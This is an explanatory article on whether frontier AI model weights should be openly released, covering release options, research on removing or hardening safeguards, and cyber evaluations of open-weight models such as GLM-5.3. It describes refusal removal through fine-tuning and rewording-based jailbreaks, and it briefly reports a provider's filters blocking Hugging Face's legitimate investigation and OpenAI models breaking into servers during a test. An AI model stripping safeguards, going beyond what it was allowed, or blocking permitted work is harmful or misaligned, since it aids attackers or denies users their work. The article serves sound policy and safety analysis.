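# Restricting the open release of frontier AI models, and the case for controlling chips instead

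## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Meta, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and recently Amazon have all published capable models. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, have mostly stayed closed. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as open-weight models get closer to the frontier. Critics fear misuse, above all in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Defenders say open release spreads the benefits of AI and stops a few companies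 from controlling it.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between a model's nodes. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026, and its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. At two bytes each, they fill a 5.6-terabyte file.

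Training finds these numbers. The developer starts with roughly random weights, has the model predict an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

Engineers measure training and inference in floating point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per token for every weight in use, and training takes six per token of training text. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the training text ran to 20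 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as 60 billion such answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of the training for free and pays only for inference.

### Why open-weight is not open source

News reports often call these models "open source", which is misleading. A programmer can read source code, correct a fault in it and rebuild the program. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way, and outsiders who lack the training data and training code cannot reproduce the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, concludes that "open source" usually overstates how transparent an AI release is. It adds that the weights alone are enough for someone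 to repurpose a model, which matters more for misuse. A release can therefore include too little for a scientist to reproduce the model but enough for an attacker to misuse it.

Open-weight licences can also place more conditions on later users than open-source software licences normally do. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre. Amazon requires users of its Ergo model to follow an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

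### The range of release options

Developers have more than two choices about how much access to give. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company knows exists to one with every component available online. Five options cover the present dispute.

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer still controls |
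|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced | Everything |
| Vetted partners | Use through a service, after a check on who they are | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Who gets in, and all use of the service |
| Public hosted service | Use through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | All use of the service |
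| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | Licence terms |
| Weights with data and code | The model and the means to rebuild it | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM | Licence terms, if any |

The same model can appear in more than one row of the table. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at the time. A developer can move a model down the table like this whenever it chooses, but it cannot move the model back up from the fourth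 row.

Vetting works much better for a hosted service than for downloadable weights. A developer can close a partner's account, but it cannot see whether a partner has passed the weights to someone else, so Solaiman judged vetting unreliable for downloads. Her example is the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

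Someone who can download a model can't necessarily run it, a distinction that *Beyond Release* (2025) draws between release and access. Even at half a byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that the download is free, but that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run Ergo on its own cloud, and has not said what hardware a customer would need at home. The largest models can therefore be run only by those who can buy or rent the inference compute, which excludes most individuals working alone but not companies, states, or criminal groups with money for servers.

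### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model runs every request on machines it controls, and this gives it five powers:

- It can monitor use, and look for accounts whose questions add up to an attack.
- It can filter, with separate programs called classifiers that check each request and each answer and block the dangerous ones.
- It can ban accounts.
- It can update the model or its filters for every user at once, for instance after somebody finds a way round them.
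- It can withdraw the model. Washington pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, recounts.

None of the five reaches a copy on someone else's machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote in July 2026 that on release "these options are lost permanently" (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Filters are the easiest to remove, because they are separate programs that the person running the copy can leave out. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they travel with the file, but a user who holds the weights can often train them away. Licence terms remain in force, but users can break them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan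 and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because each copy is complete and works without any connection to the developer. The developer cannot disable the copies and has no list of who holds them. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Any judgement about whether a model is too dangerous to release must therefore come before release and allow for how others may later modify it.

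The same facts are why many customers want open weights. A hospital or a bank can run the model without sending its data to anyone. AISI lists this among the benefits, along with low cost, adaptation to particular tasks, safety research that needs the weights, and a model that no provider can change or discontinue. Providers' filters also sometimes block legitimate users. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial frontier model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

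### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. It only adjusts the existing weights slightly, so it costs a tiny fraction of the original training run. Bengio and colleagues give legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages as ordinary uses. But training on a few examples of compliance with harmful requests can weaken the refusals that the developer trained in, and Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they receive the customer's data and can reject it. No company has that control when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

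Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student's builder sends the teacher a very large number of questions and trains the student to give similar answers. Keeping the teacher's weights closed slows distillation but doesn't block it, because the builder needs only the answers. If the public can query a closed model, its developer can only watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models this way. Moonshot denied it, and several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, as GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports. Open weights make distillation easier because the builder can run the teacher on private machines and record its probabilities for every possible token, whereas a hosted service may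 show only the chosen words.

### How the question became urgent

In 2019 OpenAI thought its language model GPT-2 might be misused, so it released four sizes of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Some researchers objected, but the staged release did keep the largest model back until the studies had run for a while. Solaiman found that developers of language models limited access more often in the years that followed.

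A company that shares a model's weights with only some people can quickly lose control of them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them for everyone. Meta deliberately published the weights of later Llama models.

Until January 2025, open-weight models had been clearly weaker than the best closed ones. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which it had released in stages in 2019 while watching what happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned the new models adversarially before release, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed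 below its thresholds for high capability.

The matter reached the White House in the summer of 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and later GLM-5.3, and on 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which reportedly matched the best American systems on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Export controls had left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and publishing the weights let outside developers improve their models for free. US officials were reportedly considering trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies that would cut off American users who lacked a licence. More than 20 companies signed a letter opposing such limits. They included Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell the cloud services and chips that open models run on, as GZERO Media points out.

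Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, including Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December. K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model with 337 points, and Ergo was the top American open-weight model with 323. The best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. But Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on the company's own software-engineering tasks, a result that outsiders cannot easily check.

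Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), published the day Kimi K3 came out. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He has also argued that openness matters less in AI than in software. The dispute raises two separate questions. The first is whether governments or developers should restrict the release of the most capable models' weights, or allow it only after testing. The second is whether controlling the chips that train and run the models would do more than controlling release.

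## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

The argument for restricting release has five premises:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards against misuse.
3. Nobody can watch how people use their own copies.
4. Nobody can reverse the release.
5. Some of the people who hold copies will use them to do harm.

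Under this argument, a developer should not publish a model's weights if all five are true of the model. The argument does not apply to models without dangerous capabilities. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, accepts that open weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw, but he wants the tests he has called for to determine whether a given model is dangerous and whether its developer can reduce the danger.

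Few people dispute that developers cannot monitor or recall copies of a model once its weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

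Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, points out that one person with access and bad intentions could leak a closed frontier model, since it is only a few terabytes of data. He thinks leaks are more dangerous than open releases, because companies test open models before publishing them. But a leak may never happen, whereas publication gives the weights to everyone who wants them.

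The technical dispute is mostly about whether people who have the weights can always remove the safeguards. If developers could build safeguards that lasted, it would matter much less that nobody can monitor or recall the copies, because the copies wouldn't be much use to an attacker.

### Why a trained refusal is easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. If the pretraining text includes virology papers and descriptions of security flaws, the model learns from them. The later training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests uses far fewer examples and scores only what the model writes. A model that refuses virology questions gets the same score whether or not it could answer them, so nothing in the process erases the knowledge.

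In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe later training as drawing out capabilities the model already gained in pretraining. Someone who removes a refusal therefore only has to undo a small change in the model's behaviour, without teaching it anything.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Deep Ignorance* that such changes are shallow. They took a model that knew some sensitive biology and applied one of the stronger methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. The model still held the biology, and further training on harmless text about other subjects quickly undid the suppression.

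The widest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences against tampering. It attacked each model in nine ways and graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model is of little use. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, so refusals failed in all of them while general ability largely survived. The grades measure compliance and the apparent quality of the answers, not whether small models like these could contribute to a real-world attack.

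Removing safeguards is also cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile training, each a single adjustment of the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models would cost more because each step needs more computation and memory. People already do this routinely. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models in 2026, safeguards hardly hindered the testing.

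### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's training, measures how much it weakens the safeguards, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt weakens them less. After many rounds, hostile training should have little effect on the safeguards, and the model should work as before for harmless uses.

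*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for making safeguards in large language models (LLMs) harder to remove. It reported that attackers could not remove them even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas a few steps had defeated earlier safeguards. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* examined several claims of durability in case studies and warned against relying on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues later left the first paper's method out of their comparisons, citing findings that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

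The same thing has happened to other defences. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other people test them, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. One reason is that inventors train and test against a narrow range of attacks, and a defence that stops one kind can fail against another. Results also depend on the attacker's settings. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, and all five defended models failed, including one that used the 2024 method.

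An attacker with a copy of the weights can also run this kind of search, for as long as it takes. The developer cannot update the copies, so its defence has to withstand every method invented after the release. A defence that passes all of today's tests might still fail in a year. Casper and colleagues think there may be a basic limit on how deeply any training after pretraining can remove knowledge.

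### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the pretraining text. If the model never learned it, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model the subject. The aim is to make the first premise false by producing a model that lacks the dangerous capability and can't easily be trained to have it.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first flagged documents by checking all the training data against a list of terms drawn from papers on sensitive biology. In the lighter version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent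 of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the sort of biology text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The models still did much worse on questions about sensitive biology than the unfiltered one. This was more than ten times as much hostile training as earlier defences had withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that it is "not a very large amount". The 300 million tokens are about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion they had used to train the models. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and attackers can easily extend a run of a hundred steps by thousands more.

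The attacker's main expense may be the training text. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, yet the collection and its test questions had cost their makers more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop most individuals but not a government.

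The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for someone with the right scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard added after pretraining stopped them from using it, but no combination of defences worked when the testers also applied hostile training. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they can look up information that was filtered out of their training data.

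It is unclear how much this weakens the protection. Sanfilippo, who defends open release, argues that a model's prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so a model with no background in a field would still be a poor assistant in it. The experiment doesn't refute him, because the model received a short passage that contained the answer. Making a weapon would require finding many documents, judging which to trust, and combining the information in them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of models but know of no direct test on large ones. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help.

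Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains filtered models' resistance to tampering at all. In their shorter tests on the same models, the advantage of filtering could vanish or reverse, although neither model's knowledge had changed. If they are right, a developer can't assume that a filtered model will resist hostile training for long.

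Rathi (who works at Anthropic) and Radford offer more encouraging evidence. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Their classifier marked the tokens about the unwanted subject, and training either skipped those tokens or hid them from the model. They had too little computing power to train a model with dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they removed medicine and tried to keep biology.

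Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model did roughly as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,500 times as many weights as their largest model. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from whatever gets past the filter, and might infer dangerous information from harmless text.

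Other researchers are trying to use the filtered material instead of discarding it. *DETER* (2026) tests whether regular adjustments during pretraining can make a subject harder for the model to learn later.

Outsiders know little about how well filtering works in the models that companies release. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such public research is rare because it is so expensive, and that companies that can afford it avoid giving details of their pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite one case in which a version of filtering proved ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Without such tests, the public can infer very little from a developer's statement that it filtered the data about how the model will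 behave once altered.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives a company one model with one set of abilities. If the company wanted to publish a model without virology and sell vetted laboratories a version with it, it would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company, and two work at Anthropic.

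One method adds a small module of extra weights to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. General text mainly trains the main weights. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main weights and the virology modules predict the text together, but each update changes the modules and changes the main weights only some of the time, or never. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in the modules. After training, the developer can delete those modules and publish the rest of the model, or keep them for trusted customers.

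Roland and colleagues built an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training text would have, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. The method was also less affected than filtering by mistakes in sorting the training text. When half the text had no labels, filtering let much of the sensitive material through, but the modules still absorbed a good part of it.

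Even so, with half the labels missing, the model without its modules predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training. The filtered model matched an ordinary one 85 per cent of the way through. Both retained considerable ability to predict sensitive text, and the unlabelled sensitive text had also trained their remaining weights. In separate tests with every text labelled, removing the modules worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which help with any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

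The test against attackers was also light. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the model's knowledge of the deleted subjects with about half a million tokens of hostile training, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a bigger effort would recover part of the lost knowledge. They measured how well the model predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether it could help with a real task.

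Amodei cited this research in July as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but it is still a long way from doing so. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so. Nobody has tried the method at frontier scale, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

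### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explains why filtering removed sensitive biology, while other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic language sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing it. A model can produce toxic language without specialist knowledge, but it can't easily infer how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory. Most of that information is in specialist papers, which a developer can remove without making the model worse at law, history or programming.

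Filtering still separates dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge only roughly. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic does not. A developer may therefore have to remove much useful biology along with the dangerous part. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine overlaps with knowledge of how to make a weapon, so vaccine researchers would lose a helpful model. Some companies might accept that loss in a model they publish, especially if they could sell a fuller version to laboratories they had vetted.

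Harmful and useful skills overlap much more in cybersecurity. To attack a program, someone has to read its code, find a mistake, work out what the mistake allows, and write and debug software that exploits it. Programmers use nearly all of these skills to fix mistakes. A filter could remove hacking manuals and published attack code, but a model that had learned to program well could probably work out many attacks from what remained. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can help. Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can cleanly separate them.

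Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on roughly 40 million tokens of academic papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training text. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting papers about security. The experiment is inconclusive because they did not test whether the model also became worse at finding flaws in real software, which is the ability that worries governments.

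A developer can make biological misuse harder by leaving material out of the training data, though no one has shown how much harder when a frontier model can search the web. Cybersecurity has no comparable remedy yet. Open-weight developers also have a strong commercial reason to keep programming ability in their models, because it is one of the abilities on which they compete most directly. Amazon, for example, compared Ergo with K3.1 Pro on software engineering.

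## What have tests and incidents shown about misuse of open-weight models?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model may gain little from it, because closed models, older open-weight models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools were already available. The dispute is therefore mostly about marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what attackers could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a standard of proof in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who claims that open weights are dangerous to take six steps:

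1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm these people could do without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences against that harm.
4. Give evidence of how much open-weight models add to the risk, allowing for those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties in the argument.

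Suppose, for example, an experiment finds that an open-weight model writes convincing phishing e-mails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. That establishes the threat but not the marginal risk, because criminals could already write such e-mails themselves or get a closed model to do it, and mail filters and browser warnings stop many of them no matter who wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on misuse and found that most studies had skipped some of the steps. They thought the evidence was stronger for image generators, which people were using to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

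The US government reached a similar view. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report concluded that the evidence did not then justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out later restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. Open-weight models at the time could explain a software flaw or draft a script, but were poor at carrying out long tasks alone. The models at the centre of the recent argument came out two years later.

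How much risk a new open-weight model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. If each model is compared only with the last open-weight one, a long series of releases can add a lot of risk even though each adds little. Comparing a new model with closed models may overstate the help attackers can already get, because a closed model may refuse to assist with an attack, or its developer may notice and close the account.

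### How well open-weight models hack

Most of the evidence since 2024 is about hacking, which testers can measure safely on isolated computers. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long tasks, for about half the running cost, and reported security researchers' fears that attacks would become cheaper to automate. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model less highly than Axios had, putting its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

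One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. The benchmark gives the model a flawed version of V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful exploit it can, and it earns points for each stage it reaches. Across 41 such flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the points, compared with 38 per cent for Opus 4.8, 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected defenders.

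CAISI tested the American models without their usual filters because it wanted to measure their full ability. The scores therefore rank what the models can do, and someone with an ordinary account would get less from the American ones.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

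UK AISI and CAISI also gave K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 finished it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

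GLM-5.3 followed in August, after Zhipu delayed it two weeks for safety work. Its download page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its improvement to later training. As Zhipu extended that training, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and scores on exploit-building benchmarks more than doubled. Zhipu intended some of this improvement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

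Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the pretrained model that Zhipu used to make GLM-5.3. Few attackers could match Zhipu's later training, which takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but a state or another AI company might.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That gap is at the short end of the four to seven months that AISI had estimated for GLM-5.2. But some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. For an attacker who could not pass the vetting, GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable hacking model available without effective safeguards.

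### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that Zhipu had released it without meaningful safeguards.

They ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench 410 times, which would be ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. It built a complete exploit in 50 of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. They also used an internal Anthropic benchmark that requires the model to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6 per cent for Mythos. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other open-weight models, had no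 successes on this benchmark, and Kumari reports the same of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show which is better. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts, or of two percentage points in a sample of 100, could easily be chance. It matters more that GLM-5.3 could sometimes do what earlier open-weight models could not do at all, although four successes are not many. Scores also depend on how the tester sets up a benchmark and what counts as success, so figures from different testers can't be compared directly. Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in only 14 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had found that the leading models reached the most serious stage for about half of the flaws.

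Benchmarks of known flaws also can't show whether a model can find new ones, so Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 on current software. In one session the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Kumari recounts that this took a day, with the model doing all but less than an hour of the work. In another test the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, which cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Anthropic says its researchers reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainers.

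These sessions are the study's closest evidence to a real attack, but they are examples and don't measure a success rate. Security researchers directed the model, and they knew what to ask for and could tell when it had gone wrong. Nobody ran the same task with a beginner, or with an expert who had no model, so the sessions don't show how much GLM-5.3 added to what either could do. Measuring that added capability is the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps.

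Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got it to engage in 64 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the technique. These percentages measure how often the model went along with the request, which is easier than completing the attack. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

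The lowest figure, 64 per cent, came from rewording the request. This worked because of a weakness in Zhipu's safety training that a closed model could also have. The 100 per cent came from a copy whose weights the testers had altered to remove the refusals, which they could do only because Zhipu had published the weights. According to Kumari, refusals in the altered copy fell from over 90 per cent to around 3 and 2 per cent on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Anthropic put the cost of the alteration at about $4,400, which is more than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues had estimated for hostile training but still a small sum for a criminal group. Many attackers wouldn't have to pay it, because other developers put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

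Anthropic stood to gain from these results. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, it was considering a public share sale, as Tom's Hardware points out, and its chief executive had spent the summer calling for tests of models like this one. But CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3's ability 12 days earlier, so the main finding doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Anyone with enough hardware can also download GLM-5.3 and repeat the ExploitBench runs. The comparison with Claude is harder to verify, because outsiders can't download Mythos Preview or repeat the tests on Anthropic's internal benchmark.

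### What Irregular found

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published another evaluation in October. It put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, in which each stage depended on the one before. The model had to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something failed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attacks at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

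The best closed models did far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. This gap looks wider than the one in Anthropic's study, but that study compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which came out several months before Astra. The two studies also tested different skills, and GLM-5.3 may be closer to the frontier at building a single exploit than at managing a long, multi-stage attack. According to Help Net Security, the first closed model to show the kind of progress Irregular saw in GLM-5.3 was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. That lag is twice CAISI's estimate, although the two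 don't measure quite the same thing.

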